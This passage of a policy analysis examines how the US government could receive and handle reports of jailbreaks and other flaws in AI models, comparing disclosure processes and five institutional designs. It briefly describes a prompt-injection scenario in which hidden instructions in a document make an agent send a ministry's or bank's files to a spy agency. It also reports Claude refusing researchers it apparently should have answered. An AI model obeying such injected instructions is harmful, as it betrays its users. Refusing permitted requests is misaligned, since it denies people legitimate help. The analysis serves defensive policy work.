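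In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were to report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. By late November, the administration had removed Cairncross too, according to *Report Reveals That Most Government Agencies Were Not Compliant* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media.

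Moving closer to the White House could give CAISI's testers more influence. They seem to have tested Fable 5 days before the June suspension, but Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision. But testers who work near the president's advisers may find it harder to give them an unwelcome answer. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry.

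Outsiders would struggle to notice if that happened. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. On 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports of the ban. The ban may have had exceptions, because NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. CAISI can handle jailbreaks well without publishing them. But if it publishes nothing about American models, a company whose jailbreak it rates as severe can't compare that rating with earlier ones.

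### Cuts at CISA

CISA would probably have to warn hospitals and power companies if attackers started using a dangerous jailbreak. Its staff fell 28%, from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. Its acting director said in March 2026 that the number had fallen further during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

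The administration's plans for CISA conflict. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that the department wanted to recruit about 600 people over a year or more, once the Senate had confirmed a new director. But the 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more posts. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports that the proposal would also cut about $700 million, on the grounds that CISA had been taking part in censorship. A developer can't tell from these plans whether the official it deals with today will still have a job next year.

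CISA has also lacked access to the models. IFP reports that the agency still didn't have Mythos weeks after Anthropic gave it to selected companies. Without the model, CISA's staff couldn't have checked a claim that someone had jailbroken it.

### Two reports from the Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published two reports in November 2026. The first examined how well 22 agencies had planned for "zero trust", a security approach in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting those already inside. PJ Media reports that 17 of the agencies had not fully followed the government's guidance. They included the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI; the Department of Homeland Security, which houses CISA; and the Department of the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software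 flaws. Some agencies had incomplete lists of the people and devices using their networks.

The GAO did not find that these gaps had led to breaches, and a department's overall rating doesn't measure how well CAISI protects its own test machines. Still, a developer has good reason to ask about CAISI's security before handing over a working jailbreak or a model without safeguards.

The second report, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), draws on interviews, published research and a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as major problems. They also described a shortage of AI skills and a lack of agreed ways to evaluate what generative AI can do in attack or defence. The GAO lists 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information and more AI training for security staff, but doesn't recommend any of them.

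The report is mainly about people who use AI to defend computer systems, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks. But an agency that can't find enough people to use AI tools is unlikely to have many who can judge a flaw in a frontier model.

### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

The NSA protects sensitive American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. Reporting a software flaw to its maker helps the agency protect networks, but keeping the flaw secret can help it break into them. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread to computers around the world, including some in British hospitals, through a Windows flaw that the NSA had exploited before its hacking tools leaked.

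The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw or keep the flaw for operations or intelligence gathering, according to the White House description quoted in *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017). Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* reports that the government published the rules in November 2017, after critics alleged that major attacks had exploited flaws it was withholding.

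An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and those with an interest in the flaw argue for disclosing it or keeping it secret. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or police work. If they can't agree, a board of officials from several departments votes. At least once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

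The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. This constrains agencies, but the officials who decide whether an interest is overriding include those who want to use the flaw, and they deliberate in secret.

### Whether the process covers flaws in models

The process applies to flaws that are "newly discovered and not publicly known", and under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known once its maker is aware of it. If Anthropic tells CAISI about a jailbreak in Claude, the board therefore has nothing to decide. This means the process gives a company no say over what the NSA does with a flaw it reported. The 2015 information-sharing act offers some protection, since its list of permitted uses doesn't obviously include offensive operations, but a jailbreak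 may not qualify for that protection.

When the government finds a flaw itself, whether the process covers it depends on the kind of flaw. A server weakness that lets someone steal a model's weights is an ordinary software vulnerability, so the process covers it. A flaw that lets hidden instructions make an AI agent send out a user's files is probably covered too.

It is less clear whether the board should consider jailbreaks. Dempsey and Grotto argued in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021) that officials should assume cybersecurity policies include AI unless there is a reason to exclude it, since AI models are software too. On that view, the board should consider a jailbreak like any other flaw. But the charter excludes misuse of a product's available features, and an official could argue that persuading a chatbot to answer a forbidden question is only that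 kind of misuse. The government doesn't appear to have published a position on this.

The NSA would probably be most tempted to keep secret the flaws that let it hijack AI agents. If a foreign ministry used an agent built on an American model, a document with hidden instructions could make the agent send the ministry's files to the NSA. The same trick would also work against an American bank that used the same agent. The process exists for cases like this, but its rules would be more useful if they mentioned AI models explicitly and gave CAISI a say in decisions.

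An ordinary jailbreak of an American model seems less valuable to a spy agency if the developer would agree to provide a version with fewer safeguards.

The process clearly applies when a government agency uses an AI model to find software flaws, but several departments can hardly argue over thousands of flaws as they can over a few dozen. When a Glasswing partner finds a flaw and tells the software's maker, the process never begins and the government loses the chance to keep the flaw secret. Company-led programmes therefore favour disclosure, regardless of what the government would have preferred.

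Critics objected that China's 48-hour rule sends reports of unfixed flaws towards an intelligence agency. American arrangements differ in important ways, because they are voluntary and disclosure is the default. But the NSA decides which models the unpublished testing framework covers, and its AI Security Center is supposed to work with developers on finding weaknesses. A company that wants to help with defence therefore can't easily avoid the NSA, which also carries out offensive operations.

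### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

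On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The decision restricted the military's use of Claude, and contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results:

- In August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under a law about adversaries who might compromise military systems. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
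- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", so the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The judges thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and not because of its public statements.

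Anthropic was still contesting the second ruling in November.

Other parts of the military seemed less worried about using Anthropic's models. Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, reported in April that Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, intended to use the strongest models regardless of politics. Xcitium's *What the Reported NSA Breach Reveals About the Growing Role of AI* (2026) describes reports that Mythos found and exploited flaws in classified NSA systems during an authorised audit. Those reports are disputed, and Xcitium has security products to sell. If they are accurate, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was relying on a company that the Pentagon had called a risk.

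The appeals court's reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants developers to fix jailbreaks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the evidence of risk included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Safeguards are supposed to make a model refuse some requests, though in this case Claude apparently refused people it should have answered. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. A developer needs that same ability to repair a safeguard after someone reports a jailbreak.

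The Pentagon's concern has some basis. A model that stops following instructions during an operation could cost lives, and a general can't switch to a competitor's model mid-operation. But the dispute puts Anthropic in an odd position, because Commerce and the White House want it to make Claude harder to misuse and to tell them when the safeguards fail, while the Pentagon treats the company's control over the model's behaviour as a danger. The designation concerns what the Pentagon and its contractors buy, so it doesn't stop Anthropic from sending the NSA a report, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to think carefully about what the report reveals.

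### Changes of direction

A company also has to consider who will run the government later. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. By then, companies had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, with a new mandate, in June 2025.

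Policy and personnel have also changed within the Trump administration. David Sacks, a technology investor, stepped down as its AI chief, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over coordinating AI policy in October 2026. The request that companies let American officials test new models before British officials lasted only weeks. Companies may not be able to rely on an official's promise about how a report will be treated if the official, the agency's name and the policy can all change within a year.

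The midterm elections will bring more change. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats' oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congress can demand documents even if they are exempt from public-records laws, so a committee could ask in the spring about a jailbreak that a company reported in confidence this winter. This might discourage some reports, but it might equally encourage companies to report promptly so that they can show the committee they acted well.

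Strengthening CAISI is less disputed. The House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill unanimously. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, calls in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* for more funding and for protecting CAISI's mission from political turnover. A law would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore, though a president could still replace its director.

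### What companies want in return

Developers want to receive information from the government as well as have a safe way to share their own. According to CSET, they have asked President Trump to confront industrial espionage and the misuse of their models by criminals, terrorists and foreign states, and to make it easier to work with national security agencies. OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. The company probably prefers a technical agency to officials who improvise, and it would benefit directly from better government testing.

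The government would need to start helping companies guard against the theft of model weights early. CSET warns that even creating the option of protecting some weights against a hostile state could take years, because companies have to serve the models to many users they can't trust. If the government's intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running highly secure facilities. CSET suggests making the Frontier Model Forum the single point of contact, so that agencies wouldn't have to brief each developer separately.

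The government has a poor record of sharing threat information quickly. In 2023, the GAO reported that a nonfederal organisation received an FBI briefing on a cyber threat about five months after the threat was identified. A developer can release several models in that time, so a warning about a jailbreak could arrive after the developer had withdrawn the affected model.

Sharing information is harder for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that companies and officials are used to exchanging unclassified information about cyberattacks, which happen constantly. Demonstrated misuse of biology is rare, and knowledge of who is attempting it is often highly classified. A developer designing a classifier therefore has to guess which questions a real attacker would ask, even though an intelligence analyst might know.

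### Five designs

Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, an office where people from different organisations combine what they know. In *AI Cybersecurity Can’t Wait for Washington*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Tews (2026) wants industry to lead. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, opposes any federal clearinghouse. In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a government coordinator, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. Another option, in a draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, is to license outside auditors.

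| Design | Who receives a report | Who decides what to do | Who could punish a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry in the lead | Companies and their partners, who in Tews's version keep the government informed | Companies | The government, for falling below minimum standards (Tews) |
| Government coordinator | A government office | That office, then specialist agencies | Depends on whether reporting is compulsory |
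| Threat fusion centre | Government and companies | Government and companies, each within its own powers | Existing agencies |
| Licensed auditors | The developer and its auditor | The developer | The government, for having no licensed auditor |
| Independent clearinghouse | A third party, which alerts developers and governments | The third party grades the flaw, and developers fix it | Existing agencies |

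### Leaving industry in charge

Tews's main example is Project Glasswing. It began under strict confidentiality at the request of its partners, who feared their findings would guide attackers. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the rules to let partners share flaws, tools and fixes with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. Tews thinks a federal agency could not have adapted so quickly. In Tews's view, the government should be a "fast-follow partner" that receives information continuously, turns successful practices into standards and sets minimum requirements.

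The Internet Governance Project cites the decline of CISA's automated system for sharing threat indicators. The number of participants fell by 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other organisations in 2024. One private platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the system's public collection. The group concludes that legal protection and a government hub produced little useful sharing, and that companies with a direct interest in protecting their own systems will do better.

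Both arguments are stronger for software flaws than for jailbreaks. A bank that scans its code with Mythos wants to know about any flaws, but a developer whose safeguards have failed has less reason to tell anyone. Several leading developers also exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. CISA's automated system is an imperfect comparison too, because its users complained that indicators lacked the context they needed to act, whereas a report of a universal jailbreak would usually include a detailed explanation.

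Industry leadership avoids much of the problem of scarce government staff and gives the NSA fewer unfixed flaws. It doesn't keep politics out, since the government cut off Anthropic's model in June even though Anthropic ran Glasswing itself. It also doesn't help developers outside the group, and the Internet Governance Project accepts that Glasswing's "club governance structure" needs to evolve. Tews could reply that attackers act within hours, so an imperfect private channel that works today is better than a public one that opens next year. This is a good reason to let companies act first, but it gives less support for letting them decide what officials hear afterwards.

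### Putting the government in charge

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes that developers, researchers and others send evidence of dangerous model abilities to a government coordinator, through voluntary or compulsory channels. The coordinator would pass important cases to agencies and other defenders who could respond. For instance, it might send a report that a model could help design a pathogen to health officials, and one about hacking to CISA. The proposal does not specifically address jailbreaks, but the same office could route reports of them.

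CAISI would be an obvious choice, but it lacks the money and stable leadership for the job. The best argument for the proposal is that a coordinator can be small, because it mostly sorts reports and other agencies do the detailed work. But CISA is also losing people, which weakens that argument. Forwarding reports to many agencies also makes it more likely that one of them will want to exploit a flaw or punish the company that reported it, so the coordinator would need strict rules about who sees what. CNAS later proposed that CAISI and the NSA reproduce reported jailbreaks together, which would bring in more expertise but make the conflict of duties central to the process.

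Hersman's fusion centre would do the most to get intelligence to companies. It would probably also be the hardest to staff, since company employees would need security clearances and the agencies would have to spare analysts who understand both AI and biology. Spy agencies would have a central role, so companies would want a firm promise that nobody would use their reports for offensive purposes. The centre would also depend on trust, which Hersman says is "running low" after the government's seemingly arbitrary behaviour in June.

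Hersman replies that low trust is the reason to build the centre before the next crisis. In June, government and industry had no shared facts and improvised the rules. If the next dispute is over a biological jailbreak, they will have even less shared information and more at stake. This argument is persuasive for threats that only intelligence agencies can see, but for an ordinary jailbreak, which a researcher can demonstrate on a laptop, a classified centre would mostly add delay.

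### Licensing auditors

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Transformer reports that developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

Using outside auditors spreads the work beyond the government's own staff, and an auditor with no intelligence role wouldn't have the NSA's conflict of duties. But the developer would be the auditor's customer, so a strict auditor might lose business. CAISI's power over licences is supposed to counter that, but CAISI may not have enough people or independence to use it well. The bill's supporters could answer that checking a few auditors takes fewer staff than testing every model. The draft also authorised $100 million for CAISI.

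Audits are also periodic, while jailbreaks can appear at any time. Unless the law required auditors to accept reports from outsiders and pass them to other developers, audits would not help a researcher who had found a jailbreak that worked on five models. The sponsors never introduced the full draft. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen incident reporting, possibly without Obernolte.

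### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the job to an organisation that is neither a developer nor a government agency. It would accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked. With specialists' help, it would grade each jailbreak on a scale that all the leading developers had helped to write. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo to allow time for a fix. Developers could also use it to exchange data for training their classifiers. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from money contributed by developers, and release figures on how often people jailbreak each model and how long fixes take.

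Telling everyone at once handles the conflict of duties better than anything else in these designs, because the NSA couldn't persuade the government to hide a jailbreak from a developer that already knew about it. The NSA could still use the jailbreak during the embargo, or for longer if the fix was only partial, so the clearinghouse might do better to notify CAISI and leave out the spy agencies unless they could help.

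Capacity would remain a problem. The clearinghouse would need people who can judge models' answers about biology, access to models without safeguards, and strong security. CERT/CC, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave use as their template, may already be short of analysts. Developers could pay for more staff, as they would for the bounties, but then the clearinghouse would depend on the companies it grades. Government funding would make it dependent on the government instead.

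Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this would be worthwhile for developers, who would hear about more flaws before attackers used them, get help from one another with fixes, and face fewer surprises from researchers who publish in frustration. In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to let an independent expert hear appeals against its severity ratings. The developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and those decisions would appear in published statistics. This would need no new institution, and a developer that refused would have to explain why.

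The hardest test for the clearinghouse is political, because officials would learn of a jailbreak while it still worked, as they did in June. But they would also receive an independent grade and know when to expect a fix, which Amazon's phone call did not give them. The embargo would mean little unless the Commerce Department agreed beforehand not to restrict a model while the developer was fixing it, except in an emergency. No private organisation could hold the department to that agreement.
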